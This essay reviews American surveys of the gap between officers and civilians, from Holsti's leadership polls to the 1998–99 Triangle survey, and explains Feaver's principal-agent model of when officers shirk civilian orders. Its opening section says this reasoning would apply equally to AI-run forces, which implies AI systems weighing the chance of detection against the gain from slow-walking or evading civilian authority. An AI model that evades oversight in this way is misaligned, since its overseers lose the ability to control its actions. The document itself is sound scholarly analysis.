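# Survey evidence on the preference gap between the military and civilians, and what it implies for AI-run forces

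## What a preference gap is and why it matters for civilian control

The civil-military gap is any systematic difference between military personnel and civilians in values, opinions, party affiliation or experience. American scholars have argued about it since the 1950s and have surveyed officers and civilians to measure it since the 1970s. The largest of these surveys, the Triangle survey of 1998–99, questioned about 4,900 people: officers marked out for promotion, influential civilians and members of the general public. Its directors, the political scientist Peter Feaver and the historian Richard Kohn, summarized it in *The Gap*, an article in The National Interest.

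Scholars run these surveys because they worry about civilian control, meaning an elected government's ability to get the military policy it wants from the people who hold the weapons. Feaver (1996), in *The Civil-military Problematique*, described the underlying problem that a country needs armed forces strong enough to do whatever civilians ask, yet subordinate enough to do only what civilians authorize. Hardly anyone expects a coup in the United States, and scholars look instead for smaller, less visible resistance. Blankshain (2020), in *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners*, repeats Kohn's list of what officers can do about a policy they dislike: frame the options to favor their own preference, predict bad consequences, leak to the press, work through allies in Congress, or carry out a decision in a way that defeats its purpose.

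Whether officers are tempted to challenge civilian control depends a good deal on the preference gap, the part of the civil-military gap that concerns what policy should be or how the military should carry it out. The political scientist Eric Nordlinger, whom Blankshain quotes, argued that soldiers have no reason to challenge civilian control when they and civilians do not differ much. This reasoning does not depend on the soldiers being human, so it would apply equally to an AI-run force, an armed organization in which AI systems make most staff and operational decisions under civilian authority.

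### Four things called "the gap"

In *Conceptualizing the civil-military gap*, Rahbek-Clemmensen, Archer and colleagues (2012) complain that scholars use the term "civil-military gap" to mean very different things, and they distinguish cultural, demographic, policy-preference and institutional gaps. A slightly different division is more useful for reading surveys because it follows the questions researchers ask.

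- **Values** are general beliefs about how people should live: religion, free speech, whether one can trust strangers.
- **Party identification** is which party, if any, a person claims as their own.
- **Policy preferences** are views on what the government should do, such as whether to send troops, how many, and under what rules.
- **Personal contact** is whether a civilian has served or knows someone who has. It is a fact about a person's life, so a contact gap can widen while nobody changes their mind about anything. Philbrick (2003), in *Civil-Military Relations*, an Army War College student paper, reports that veterans fell from over 75 percent of the House of Representatives in 1971 to around 25 percent three decades later.

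Only policy preferences bear directly on obedience, since an order is a policy that somebody has to carry out. Going to church more often than the average senator gives an officer no reason to slow down a deployment. Values matter when an order conflicts with or supports them. In the 1993 fight over whether gay men and lesbians could serve openly, a moral view and a policy preference were nearly the same.

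Party affiliation is a weaker sign of a preference gap than it appears, because a Republican colonel can agree with a Democratic president's war plan. It affects civilian control mostly through trust. Feaver and Kohn, writing in The National Interest, feared that civilian leaders would discount the advice of a military they saw as partisan. Limited contact between civilians and the military can also weaken control, because civilians with no experience of the armed forces may find it harder to judge whether military advice is sound or whether a general is stalling.

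Cohen and Cohen (2022), in *Beyond the Conventional Civil–Military "Gap"*, argue from Israel's experience that it is more accurate to think of several groups with shifting divisions between them than of two homogeneous communities, "the military" and "civilians", as the discussion so far has done. In the American case, the main division to consider is between officers and enlisted personnel. Blankshain warns that the make-up of these two groups differs significantly, so a survey figure for officers is weak evidence about enlisted personnel.

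### Huntington against Janowitz

The political scientist Samuel Huntington thought civilians should accept the gap. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), he described officers as members of a profession and proposed a bargain, which he called objective control, in which civilians leave officers alone in their field of expertise and officers stay out of politics. He held that bringing liberal values into the armed forces would make them worse at fighting. This created a problem during the Cold War, which looked likely to last, because a liberal society could not simply suspend its values until it was over. Huntington thought society should instead adopt values closer to the military's. *Agency Theory*, an essay on whether Feaver's ideas suit African states, quotes his view that security required "a shift in basic American values from liberalism to conservatism".

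The sociologist Morris Janowitz wanted the military to move toward civilian values, rather than the reverse. In *The Professional Soldier* (1960), he observed that the line between war and peace was getting hard to draw and that armed forces increasingly acted as a constabulary. He thought officers doing that work must understand politics and absorb many of the values of the society they serve. On this view, officers remain distinct from civilians, but a wide gap in values is a reason for concern.

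History was not kind to Huntington's forecast. *Agency Theory* relays Feaver's reply that the Cold War years brought the civil rights movement, a larger welfare state and more court-protected individual rights, so the United States came through without the conservative turn that Huntington had called a requirement. The essay also raises a problem of circularity. Huntington explains civilian control by military professionalism, and then makes willing submission to civilians part of what professionalism means. (It allows that he may escape the circle if officers submit in exchange for autonomy, but then he is already halfway to a theory of incentives.)

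Feaver argues that Huntington and Janowitz both rely on something inside the officer (professional identity for Huntington, shared values for Janowitz) and say little about how civilians control the military from day to day.

According to Feaver and Kohn in The National Interest, the debate revived in the 1990s. Followers of Janowitz feared that the all-volunteer force had moved to the right of the country and would slip out of civilian control. Followers of Huntington blamed a civilian elite that was out of touch with both soldiers and the public, and thought the military's habit of subordination was so strong that the gap did not endanger civilian control. A survey can settle how far apart the groups were, but judging whether that distance leads to disobedience requires an account of why officers obey.

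### Disobedience as a calculation

In *Armed Servants* (first published in 2003), Feaver (2005) borrows from economics the idea of a principal, who gives a task, and an agent, who carries it out. Here elected civilians are the principal and the military is the agent. The agent is "working" when it diligently does what the principal asked and "shirking" when it does what it prefers instead. Even a general who fights energetically is shirking if he pursues an objective other than the one civilians set, and so is one who inflates the estimated cost of a mission to get it cancelled. *Agency Theory* compares civilian leaders to a car owner who has to take the mechanic's word for what needs fixing.

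Civilians move first, by deciding how closely to watch. Close watching is costly, and Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* spells out what follows: the higher the cost, the less intrusive the monitoring, and the less likely that civilians will detect shirking. Officers then decide whether to obey, given what they expect to happen if they do not. Stripped down a long way from Feaver's full game, shirking pays when

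*gain from having one's own way > chance of detection × cost of punishment*

and the gain grows with the preference gap.

Suppose a president orders a withdrawal in six months, but the commander would rather take nine. Getting his way is worth 10 units to the commander, punishment would take away 50, and he puts the chance of detection at 30 percent. The expected penalty is 0.3 × 50 = 15, which is more than 10, so he complies. Now suppose he wants two years, and getting that is worth 20. If the penalty and the chance of detection stay the same, he delays, because 20 is more than 15. To make him comply without changing his preference or the penalty, the president has to raise the chance of detection above 40 percent, since 0.4 × 50 = 20.

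That assumes that everyone who is caught is punished. Feaver's main change to the economists' version is to drop this assumption, because punishing a popular general is politically damaging. If the commander thinks the president would punish only half of what he detects, detection has to exceed 80 percent. In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, Bessner and Lorber (2012) examine when civilians do punish, using two cases where they see little doubt that insubordination occurred: Douglas MacArthur's defiance of Harry Truman during the Korean War, for which Truman fired him, and Colin Powell's part in defeating Bill Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly.

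A survey of preferences measures, at best, the left-hand side of the inequality. A wide gap may produce no disobedience if the military is watched closely and punishment is credible, while a moderate gap that nobody polices may produce plenty. Evidence that a gap has widened is therefore evidence of more temptation to disobey, or of a greater need for oversight, but not evidence that anyone has disobeyed.

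The gap can harm strategic planning even when officers obey. The political scientist Risa Brooks, whose work Blankshain summarizes, argues that a state assesses strategy best when civilian and military preferences are close and civilians are clearly dominant, and worst when preferences diverge and the two sides share power. Her example of a mixed case is the planning for what would follow the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Civilians were firmly in charge, but they disagreed with the military over Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's plans to transform it. Civilian oversight kept officers obedient but also cut short discussion that might have improved the plan for Iraq.

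Civilians can also narrow the gap itself by choosing which officers to promote or trying to shape what officers want. Later surveys provide evidence on both methods, which are called selection and socialization. According to Blankshain, Lindsay Cohn lists a low average difference in preferences as one source of civilian control, along with supporting institutions, competent civilian leaders, a culture of subordination, and monitoring with punishment.

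*Principled Agents* (2017) accepts the framework but finds it too narrow. Orders are often ambiguous, and the article argues that each of the four American services interprets them through its own culture. An Army general and an Air Force general could then carry out the same policy differently without either of them weighing the odds of getting caught. The article also examines the bargaining that takes place between the time officers give advice and the time they execute policy, which a model of obedience to a finished order misses. In *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, Coletta and Feaver (2006) expect more tacit bargaining over how many resources the president will commit to a crisis as technology lets civilians see more and officers feel their autonomy shrinking. Better detection therefore moves the conflict into bargaining and may not remove it.

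### What to do, and who decides

Officers can disagree with civilians about a policy while agreeing about whose decision it is. George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, opposed the 1942 invasion of North Africa, but Feaver and Kohn note in The National Interest that he did not consider resigning over it.

Feaver separates the two matters by distinguishing two kinds of civilian goal, which *Agency Theory* sets out in detail. Functional goals concern the task: whether the military is doing what civilians asked, with full effort and reasonable competence. Relational goals concern authority. They include whether civilians actually make the key decisions, whether they choose which decisions to leave to officers, and whether the military avoids conduct that would weaken civilian supremacy in the long run. A general who ignores his instructions has shirked even if he wins the war. Feaver's reason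 is democratic. Civilians have what he calls "the right to be wrong", so their authority does not depend on their being good at strategy.

Not every officer grants them that right. Blankshain cites Andrew Milburn, a Marine lieutenant colonel, who argued that an officer must disobey even a legal order if it is likely to harm the nation, the military or his subordinates without a clearly greater benefit. Kohn answered that the American military has no moral autonomy. Most disputes are milder, and in those it is easy to mistake argument for defiance. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Military-Civilian Gap* objected to the alarm over the Triangle findings on these grounds, calling it "preposterous" to say that the composition of the force is none of the force's business. The objection is partly fair. Advising is part of an officer's job, and strong advice in private takes no decision away from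 anyone, but it becomes a problem when it comes with a threat.

The commander gains more by shirking if he disagrees with the withdrawal, but his view of who should decide affects what he loses by it. *Agency Theory* explains that Feaver treats honor, including the ethic of subordination, as one of the military's own preferences, and one that weakens the impulse to shirk. An officer who believes the decision belongs to the president loses self-respect by evading it, even if nobody finds out. The newer theory keeps a place for Huntington's professionalism in this way. A survey that asks officers only which policies they favor leaves out their views on who should decide, which also matter for control.

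### How to read the surveys

A survey's results can describe only its sampling frame, the list or population from which researchers pick the people they approach. *Officers and Civilians* (2025) compares over 1,000 alumni of Canada's military colleges with the general population, so it leaves out officers who entered by another route. *Is There a Public–Military Gap in the United States?* compares 470 active-duty American officers with a representative sample of the public. Much earlier work instead used the civilian elite, meaning influential civilians sampled separately, as the comparison group. *Is There a Public–Military Gap in the United States?* calls that comparison sound for studying foreign policy decisions, since elites are the people most likely to influence them. The choice of comparison group can greatly change the measured gap, because officers can be well to the right of the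 civilian elite but much closer to the public.

The response rate is the share of people approached who answer. A low rate biases a survey when people's willingness to answer is related to their opinion on the question. Suppose 600 of 1,000 officers oppose a policy. If 40 percent of the opponents reply but only 20 percent of the other officers do, the researchers receive 240 replies from opponents and 80 from the rest. The survey then shows 75 percent opposition, when the true figure is 60 percent.

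Weighting corrects for some differences in who replies to a survey. If women make up a fifth of an officer corps but only a tenth of the replies, researchers can count each woman's answer twice and each man's a little less than once. This works only for traits whose true share they know, and it doesn't help if the women who replied think differently from those who didn't.

A gap is usually a difference in percentages. If 60 percent of officers and 40 percent of civilians favor a policy, the gap is 20 percentage points. With random samples of 470 officers and 1,000 civilians, and opinion split about evenly, the margin of error on the difference is roughly five and a half points either way, so a four-point gap could easily be due to chance. Part of a gap can also arise because the two groups differ in sex, age, race and education. This part, called a composition effect, disappears when researchers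 compare officers and civilians who are alike in those traits.

A single survey, however large, cannot show a trend. Differences between colonels and lieutenants don't establish a change over time, since colonels may differ because they are older, because service changed them, or because those who thought otherwise left. To show that a gap has grown, researchers have to ask the same question again, in the same words, of people from a comparable sampling frame. Even then, the meaning of a question can shift. For example, officers who say they trust the government may mainly be expressing their opinion of the current president.

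Finally, surveys record stated preferences, or what respondents say they want, whereas the theory of shirking concerns preferences revealed by people's choices. An officer asked about obeying unwelcome orders knows which answer his profession expects, and he may give it even if he would act differently.

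## Party and values among officers and civilians, 1976 to 1999

Several years before he helped direct the Triangle survey, Richard Kohn argued in a 1994 essay, "Out of Control", that civilians were losing control of military policy, though he put the chance of a military takeover at "virtually nil". He thought the worst breach of civilian control came in the fight over openly gay service just after Bill Clinton's election. Air & Space Forces Magazine, which rejected his diagnosis, quotes his judgment that "defiance at the top led to resistance all down the line".

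Some officers did not hide their dislike of Clinton. Tom Wall, who had commanded an Army training battalion, told The Christian Science Monitor for *America's military* (2000) that colleagues criticized the president openly at work, which he had never heard before in a career that began in the mid-1970s. He shared some of their feelings but thought such feelings should be kept at home. The National Interest's *Tradition Abandoned* describes the officer corps as viewing Clinton and his circle with "ill-concealed antipathy". The essay also criticizes the Republicans for using their 1996 convention to present themselves as the "pro-military" party.

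In 1997 the journalist Thomas Ricks published *Making the Corps*, a book about Marines. The Marines he interviewed thought civilian life dissolute and military life disciplined and honorable, according to the summary in Brooks and Grewal's *Twice the Citizen* (2022). The same year Defense Secretary William Cohen gave a speech at Yale that almost everyone in this debate later cited. In the version that Feaver and Kohn quote in The National Interest, Cohen claimed to see "a chasm developing between the military and civilian worlds". Air & Space Forces Magazine prints more of the sentence, and there Cohen is warning of a possible chasm, since he calls it one of his challenges "to somehow prevent a chasm from developing". In the later publicity for Feaver and Kohn's *Soldiers and Civilians*, the book of the Triangle project, Cohen declares that a chasm "is opening".

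Much of what the followers of Janowitz and Huntington argued about could be measured, including whether officers were far more religious than the country and whether the civilian elite wanted to use the armed forces as a laboratory for social change. But both camps relied mostly on anecdotes, as Feaver and Kohn complain in The National Interest. Lindsay Cohn, who worked on the Triangle project, said the same to The Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, in 1999. The one substantial exception was a series of surveys that the political scientist Ole Holsti had been running at Duke University for two decades.

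### Holsti's leadership surveys

In 1976, Holsti and his colleague James Rosenau mailed questionnaires to American leaders to find out how the Vietnam War had changed their views on foreign policy. Holsti repeated the survey every four years through 1996, for a total of six waves. *Foreign Policy Leadership Project, 1976-1996* (Holsti and Rosenau, 1999) lists the sources of civilian respondents as *Who's Who* (a directory of prominent people), labor unions, the foreign service, the press, politics and the clergy. It also lists the Defense Department and the National War College, which educates senior officers. The mix varied from wave to wave.

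These surveys were large for their kind. *The Structure of Foreign Policy Attitudes among American Leaders* reports 2,282 respondents in 1976, 2,502 in 1980 and 2,515 in 1984. For 1988, a grant abstract on Grantome, a website that lists research grants, describes a mailing to 2,200 leaders, which is fewer than the number who responded in 1984.

Holsti and Rosenau asked many questions about current events, including the Iran hostage crisis in 1980, Grenada in 1984 and Bosnia in 1996. Throughout, they repeated a core set of questions on the goals of foreign policy, the causes of war, threats to national security and domestic issues. They also recorded each respondent's party, political orientation and military service. Although the project was about foreign policy, it produced the best available record of officers' party identification over time.

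According to *A Politicized Military?*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of Holsti's results, nearly half of the senior officers called themselves independents in 1976 and only a third called themselves Republicans. By 1996, 22 percent called themselves independents and 67 percent called themselves Republicans. Holsti thought such a partisan officer corps was probably unprecedented in American history.

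Officers' descriptions of their own ideology changed less, and not all in one direction. The share calling themselves "somewhat liberal" fell from 14 percent in 1976 to 3 percent in 1996. The share calling themselves "very conservative" also fell, from a peak of 17 percent in 1984 to 10 percent in 1996. How reliable these changes are depends on how many officers answered in each wave. If 150 did, the margin of error on a change between two waves would be about 11 points for a share near one half, about 6 points for the "somewhat liberal" share and nearly 8 points for the "very conservative" share. The 34-point rise in Republicans would be far outside the margin of error, and the 11-point fall in the "somewhat liberal" share would also be outside it, but the 7-point fall in the "very conservative" share could be noise.

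The differences on policy were more mixed. According to The Wilson Quarterly, Holsti found officers much more conservative than civilian leaders on social questions such as gay rights, but only somewhat more conservative on economic ones. He found no consistent evidence that these gaps were growing, and on a few questions the two groups had moved closer together since the end of the Cold War. In 1976, 64 percent of civilian leaders and 56 percent of officers thought it vital to enlist the United Nations in settling international disputes. By 1996, about 77 percent of each group thought so. A gap remained over "fostering international cooperation", which 57 percent of civilians and 40 percent of officers considered very important in 1996.

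The abstract of Holsti's *A Widening Gap between the U.S. Military and Civilian Society?* (1998) reports that the ideological chasm between military and civilian leaders had "widened significantly", largely because officers increasingly identified with conservative Republicanism. It also reports that the two groups had begun to converge on some issues, which explains how people could take opposite lessons from the article. The evidence of widening was weakest on the issue questions, which bear most directly on obedience.

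Holsti's surveys compared officers with other leaders, such as editors, clergy and union officials. They could show officers moving away from those groups, but without a sample of the public, they could not show whether officers were moving away from ordinary Americans.

### How the Triangle survey worked

Feaver and Kohn ran the project at the Triangle Institute for Security Studies, a consortium of faculty from Duke, the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and North Carolina State University. They had a grant from the Smith Richardson Foundation and help from roughly two dozen experts, and Holsti joined them in 1997. They surveyed respondents in the fall of 1998 and the spring of 1999 about social and moral issues, foreign and defense policy, casualties, and the proper roles of officers and civilians. In *More Deferential but Also More Political*, Krebs and Ralston (2021) call the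 survey more comprehensive than any other on American views of civil-military relations, before or since.

The survey covered about 4,900 people. Brooks and Grewal count 2,901 active-duty officers and cadets among them, and a private survey firm interviewed 1,001 members of the general public. The remaining 1,000 or so were civilian elites, whom the researchers drew from selected groups of civilian leaders.

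The researchers gave questionnaires to officers at the military's own schools. Officers compete for places at the staff colleges in mid-career, and compete harder for places at the war colleges, which they attend as lieutenant colonels and colonels (or the naval equivalents). New generals and admirals must take a short course called Capstone. Sampling from these schools suits a study of civilian control because it reaches the people who will run the armed forces in five or ten years, but it misses the much larger number of officers who will never rise that far.

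One of the fullest accounts of who answered comes from a law professor who wanted the data for another purpose. Carpenter (2016), in *Evidence of the Military's Sexual Assault Blind Spot*, was studying the senior officers who decide whether to prosecute sexual assault. He gives these figures for five schools or groups of schools:

| School | Questionnaires sent | Returned | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
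| Naval War College | 425 | 334 | 79% |
| Capstone | 157 | 68 | 43% |
| Army Command and General Staff College | 250 | 93 | 37% |
| National Defense University | 575 | 156 | 27% |
| Army War College | 325 | 72 | 22% |

The five schools returned 723 of 1,732 questionnaires, or 42 percent. The Naval War College received about a quarter of the questionnaires and supplied 46 percent of the replies. The distribution method doesn't explain the Naval War College's higher response rate, since it and the Army War College both gave the questionnaire to whole classes and sent the answers back in bulk.

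The 723 are also only a quarter of the 2,901 people in the military sample. The researchers surveyed reserve officers, as well as cadets at the service academies and in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), which trains officers at civilian universities. Even the war college classrooms contained some civilians and foreign officers. After removing the civilians, the reservists and the incomplete questionnaires, Carpenter had 546 active-duty officers. A percentage for "officers in the Triangle survey" can therefore describe quite different groups, depending on whom an analyst kept.

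The Air Force chief of staff denied the researchers access to the Air University, which houses that service's staff and war colleges, and the Marine commandant closed the Marine Corps schools to them. Air Force and Marine officers entered the sample only if they were studying at another service's school or a joint one. Air Force officers make up 18 percent of Carpenter's subsample, against 32 percent of the officer corps. Marines, the subjects of the book that did much to start the debate, are adequately represented at about 10 percent, but that is only 49 people.

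The imbalance seems to have had little effect on the figures for ideology. When Carpenter weighted each service by its true size, the share of officers who called themselves conservative stayed between 67 and 68 percent. Weighting by rank makes slightly more difference, raising the share to about 71 percent. Majors and naval officers of the same grade leaned further right than their seniors, and they make up half of the officers from major to one-star general but only 13 percent of his subsample. He judged neither correction necessary, because the differences between services and between ranks were small enough to be due to chance.

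Low response rates are harder to correct. Carpenter points out that staff and war college students are similar in age, income and education, which reduces the risk of bias, but he accepts that liberal officers may have been less willing to reply. This could affect the party figures below, in which Republicans make up 64 percent of the replies. If only half of the officers were Republicans, Republicans would have had to be about 1.8 times as likely to answer as everyone else to reach that figure, which is possible. If the true share were still one third, as in 1976, they would have had to be 3.6 times as likely, which is very hard to believe.

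Comparisons with the public have another weakness, because the researchers interviewed the public by telephone but surveyed officers and the civilian elite on paper. People often give more socially acceptable answers to an interviewer by telephone than they do on paper. The public also answered fewer questions than the officers, though the questions they shared had the same wording. Carpenter reports that RAND Corporation researchers, who later reanalyzed the data, discussed these problems and avoided them by comparing only officers and the civilian elite.

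Enlisted personnel make up most of the armed forces, but the main military sample left most of them out. One of the project's papers did cover the attitudes of new enlisted personnel. According to The Christian Science Monitor, young adults entering the enlisted ranks were less Republican than those entering college. Treating the officers' answers as the views of "the military" would therefore have misrepresented these recruits.

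### What officers and civilians believed

Feaver and Kohn reported in The National Interest that officers held much more conservative values than the civilian elite, but not more conservative values than the general public.

Large majorities of officers opposed removing books from public libraries, whether the books opposed religion (89 percent), favored communism (94 percent) or favored homosexuality (82 percent). Feaver and Kohn say this is more support for free speech than a random sample of the public would show. The Christian Science Monitor compared the officers' answers with a Pew survey in which more than half of the public wanted "books containing dangerous ideas" banned from public school libraries. The Pew question was about schools and did not name a kind of book, so the exact size of the difference means little, but the difference is too large to come from wording alone.

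The newspaper also compared officers with the public on handguns and abortion. It reported that 69 percent of officers favored strict handgun controls, against 56 percent of the public in a Pew survey. On abortion, 65 percent of officers would leave the decision to women and their doctors, while 57 percent of the public in an ABC News/Washington Post poll wanted abortion legal in most circumstances. These comparisons are weaker because the differences are smaller and the two abortion surveys used different questions. Still, they are evidence against describing the officer corps of 1999 as a stronghold of the religious right.

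One of the widest gaps between officers and the public was over trust. Among officers, 65 percent agreed that most people can be trusted, as did 60 percent of the civilian elite, while a strong majority of the public answered that "you can't be too careful". The divide was between elites and everyone else, and had little to do with military service. Educated people tend to be more trusting and more tolerant of unpopular books, so officers' high level of education may explain a good part of their difference from the public on these questions.

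Officers and influential civilians attended services and prayed about equally often, which does not support well the claim that officers were far more religious than other elites. They differed more on belief. Eighteen percent of officers and 11 percent of the civilian elite thought the Bible was the word of God, to be taken literally, and another 48 and 34 percent thought it was inspired but not literal. Feaver and Kohn call these differences "not strikingly large". That is fair for literalism, which is what people usually have in mind when they worry about fundamentalists in uniform. But the gap is a sizable 21 points when the two answers are combined, with 66 percent of officers and 45 percent of the civilian elite regarding the Bible as inspired.

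The evidence also did not support the claim by Huntington's followers that the civilian elite was hostile to the military. Only 7 percent of influential civilians thought that redressing historical discrimination was a "very important" role for the armed forces, and 23 percent called it at least "important", compared with 1 and 14 percent of the military. So the civilian elite was more open to using the military for social change, but more than three quarters did not consider this important. Officers were hostile to the news media, but two of the project's researchers examined major daily newspapers over six months and counted more than two positive stories about the military for every negative one.

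Officers were very pessimistic about the moral health of civilian society, and they strongly believed that it would be better off if it adopted military ways. The civilian elite was just as pessimistic but did not think the military could help improve it. This finding comes closest to confirming what Ricks had heard from Marines. Yet the same officers said that most people can be trusted, and they had more confidence in government institutions than civilians did, even under a president many of them disliked. The timing may have added to some officers' pessimism, since the new generals and admirals at Capstone received their questionnaires in December 1998, the month the House impeached Clinton over his conduct in the Lewinsky affair.

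Officers differed most from both civilian groups on whether gay people should be allowed to serve openly. Seventy-six percent of officers opposed it, while more than half of the civilian elite and of the public favored it. The gap in support is at least 26 points, even if every officer who did not object was in favor. Slightly more than a quarter of officers said they would leave the service if the policy changed. Officers also opposed expanding combat roles for women, but only 6 percent said they would leave if women joined ground combat units. These are stated preferences, and an officer with 15 years toward a pension can say on a questionnaire that they would resign without giving up the pension.

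*The civil-military gap in the United States* (Szayna, 2007) reports RAND's Army-sponsored reanalysis of the Triangle data. Szayna and his colleagues looked for differences between military and civilian elites that bore on civilian control or military effectiveness, and found few. The main exceptions were women in combat, sexual harassment policy and gay service, personnel questions that divided the two elites unusually sharply. Civilians were also asking the military to change on these issues.

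Carpenter's active-duty officers were well to the right of the public on two measures, which complicates the placement of officers between the civilian elite and the public. Among officers with an opinion, 60 percent favored encouraging mothers to stay at home with their children, compared with 35 percent of a general public sample. And 67 percent of officers described themselves as conservative, compared with 43 percent of the public.

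The claim that officers were no more conservative than the public depends on which questions are compared. It holds for free speech, and apparently for guns and abortion, but not for gay people serving in the military, mothers' employment or whether people called themselves conservative. Feaver and Kohn could still be right about officers' positions on most issues. A person can call himself conservative and oppose banning books, and the word may mean something different to a colonel with a master's degree than to the average voter.

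### Eight Republicans for every Democrat

The Triangle survey's finding on party identification drew the most attention. Among officers, 64 percent identified as Republicans and 27 percent as independents or as having no party, and there were eight Republicans for every Democrat. The civilian elite and the public were each split about evenly between the parties.

Feaver and Kohn present this as the end of a trend in which the Republican share nearly doubled, from 33 percent, over a generation. The starting point comes from Holsti's surveys, so the trend joins two projects:

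| Officers | Republican | Independent or no party | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 (Holsti) | 33% | 46% | 21% |
| 1996 (Holsti) | 67% | 22% | 11% |
| 1998–99 (Triangle) | 64% | 27% | 9% |

The last column is what remains after subtracting Republicans and independents, and it is nearly all Democrats. The Republican share rose by 31 points, while the independent share fell by 19 and the remainder by 12. Democrats were never more than about a fifth of these officers, even in 1976. The larger change was that the typical senior officer no longer declined to name a party, which affects an old professional norm as well as the balance between the parties.

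Combining the two projects is reasonable because they reached nearly the same result with different samples, and Holsti's series shows the rise even without the Triangle data. Holsti drew his officers from the National War College and the Defense Department, while the Triangle researchers added several more schools and junior ranks. Small differences between the last two rows are therefore not evidence of a real change, such as officers drifting back toward independence after 1996.

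Feaver and Kohn were careful not to read too much into officers calling themselves Republicans on a questionnaire, which is a mild form of partisanship. They had asked no other questions about party, so they had no systematic evidence on whether officers who identified with a party did anything more to support it. But they had anecdotes of senior officers telling junior ones which party they belonged to, or writing letters to newspapers that criticized one party. They also noted that officers did not hold the "hard right" views some observers had expected.

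Holsti, who had followed the trend longer than anyone, told The Duke Chronicle that a reputation as a partisan organization was "not in the military's interest". The Wilson Quarterly reports that he considered most proposed solutions impractical, including a return to the draft and new ROTC programs at elite universities. Even Samuel Huntington, who had wanted the country to become more like its conservative officers, endorsed *Soldiers and Civilians* as "balanced". He singled out the "Republicanization" of the officer corps as one of the trends that worried the editors, and summarized their verdict as cause for concern but not a crisis.

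Officers tended to take such studies as an accusation. Lieutenant General Richard Chilcoat, the president of the National Defense University, told The Christian Science Monitor that officers were not practicing partisan politics and that "a strain of liberalism" ran through them. His own institution had returned barely a quarter of its questionnaires. The National Interest's *Why the Gap Matters* observes that soldiers felt wounded by the mistrust the studies implied, since their daily experience of congressional committees and hesitant political appointees gave little sign of a military out of control. Air & Space Forces Magazine cited the finding that officers were slightly less conservative than the public and asked who, then, was out of step. The question has some force against the civilian elite, but it is a weaker response to the figures on party affiliation, because the public was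 evenly divided and the officers were not.

### Was the gap widening?

The evidence that Cohen's chasm was growing is much thinner than the evidence on how wide it was. Kohn told The Duke Chronicle in 1999 that the project's researchers had found no direct evidence of widening, only developments that suggested it, such as the legacy of Vietnam, the end of the draft and the military's difficulty in adjusting to the end of the Cold War. The newspaper nonetheless opened its report by saying that the survey showed the gap "may be widening", and many readers remembered that version.

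Holsti asked officers and civilian leaders the same question about party for 20 years, which provides the repeated measurements needed to establish a trend. He attributed the growing gap between the two groups mainly to change among the officers, and nothing in the Triangle data casts doubt on this. It is less certain whether officers also moved away from the general public, but the public was still evenly split between the parties in 1999, so it had clearly not shifted as the officers had.

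In Holsti's surveys, officers' other views did not always move with their party identification. Republicans gained 34 points among his officers between 1976 and 1996. Over the same years, officers and civilian leaders came to agree more about the United Nations, and the share of very conservative officers was lower in 1996 than in 1984. Some officers may have kept the same opinions and changed only their party label, as the parties and their attitudes to the military changed.

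Most of the Triangle survey's questions on values have no earlier measurement for comparison. Nobody asked a similar group of officers in 1976 about library books or the inspiration of the Bible, so the 21-point gap on the Bible might have been 10 points a generation earlier, or 30. The gap on gay service may have grown simply because civilian opinion moved while officers' opinion did not, but the survey cannot test that either.

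Krebs and Ralston complain that scholars and pollsters failed to repeat identical questions even occasionally in the two decades after the Triangle survey. In June 2021 they repeated many of the Triangle questions themselves, but they surveyed 913 members of the public and did not sample officers.

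## What officers and civilians said about using force and who decides, 1998 to 2004

Disagreements between officers and civilian leaders about the use of force concern the orders themselves, while disagreements about the Bible need not affect operations. The Triangle researchers asked about the use of force at length, and Feaver analyzed the answers with Christopher Gelpi, another political scientist at Duke. In *Choosing Your Battles* (2004), they also compare the survey with the record of American conflicts since 1816.

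### When to fight, and how hard

Civilians who had never served were more willing than officers to use force, especially where no vital national interest was at stake. But once they had decided to intervene, these civilians were also more willing to limit how the military fought, while officers wanted to go all out and win quickly. Feaver and Gelpi concluded that the stereotype of eager civilians and reluctant warriors has considerable merit, according to Andrew Bacevich of Boston University, who reviewed their book for the Independent Institute.

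The 1999 air war over Kosovo is an example of these limits. Clinton announced on the first night that he did not intend to send ground troops, and NATO's pilots had orders to bomb from 15,000 feet. Lacquement, an Army officer who taught at the Naval War College, argues in *The Casualty-Aversion Myth* (2004) that the announcement let Serbian forces scatter and hide, and that the altitude made it harder to hit them without killing civilians. He suspects that riskier tactics would have ended the war sooner and with fewer deaths overall.

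When officers and civilians disagree about whether to intervene, the disagreement mostly affects the advice officers give, since they argue about it before anyone has issued an order. Disagreement over limits on the operation lasts as long as the operation does. Officers have to apply restrictions they dislike, often where no civilian is watching, so they have many more chances to shirk. The two disagreements may also be connected. An officer who expects civilians to restrict an operation has a reason to oppose it from the start, and one who demands overwhelming force makes a small intervention look too expensive.

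Feaver and Kohn reported in The National Interest that influential civilians were no more optimistic than officers about how well the military would perform in constabulary missions, but were somewhat more eager to use it for humanitarian operations. For these missions, the gap looks like a difference in preferences rather than in beliefs about what the military could do.

Veterans in civilian life agreed with the officers about using force. Bacevich quotes the book's comparison of elite veterans to Colin Powell and elite nonveterans to Madeleine Albright, Clinton's secretary of state. The division was therefore between people with some military experience and people with none. If so, a government can narrow the gap by including more veterans, even if officers' views stay the same.

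### How many deaths are acceptable

Feaver and Gelpi published the survey's best-known numbers on November 7, 1999, in a Washington Post article, *How Many Deaths Are Acceptable?* The researchers had reminded respondents that 43 Americans died in Somalia, 383 in the Gulf War, roughly 54,000 in Korea, 58,000 in Vietnam and 400,000 in World War II. They then named three missions that a president might order, and asked for the highest number of American military deaths that would be acceptable to achieve each goal. These are the average answers:

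| Mission | Officers | Civilian elite | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilize a democratic government in Congo | 284 | 484 | 6,861 |
| Prevent Iraq from obtaining weapons of mass destruction | 6,016 | 19,045 | 29,853 |
| Defend Taiwan against a Chinese invasion | 17,425 | 17,554 | 20,172 |

The officers here are the 623 whom the services had selected for advanced schooling, and the civilian elite are 683 people who had never served. The two groups gave almost the same average answer for Taiwan, the most traditional mission. For Iraq, the officers' average was about a third of the civilians', and for Congo about three fifths.

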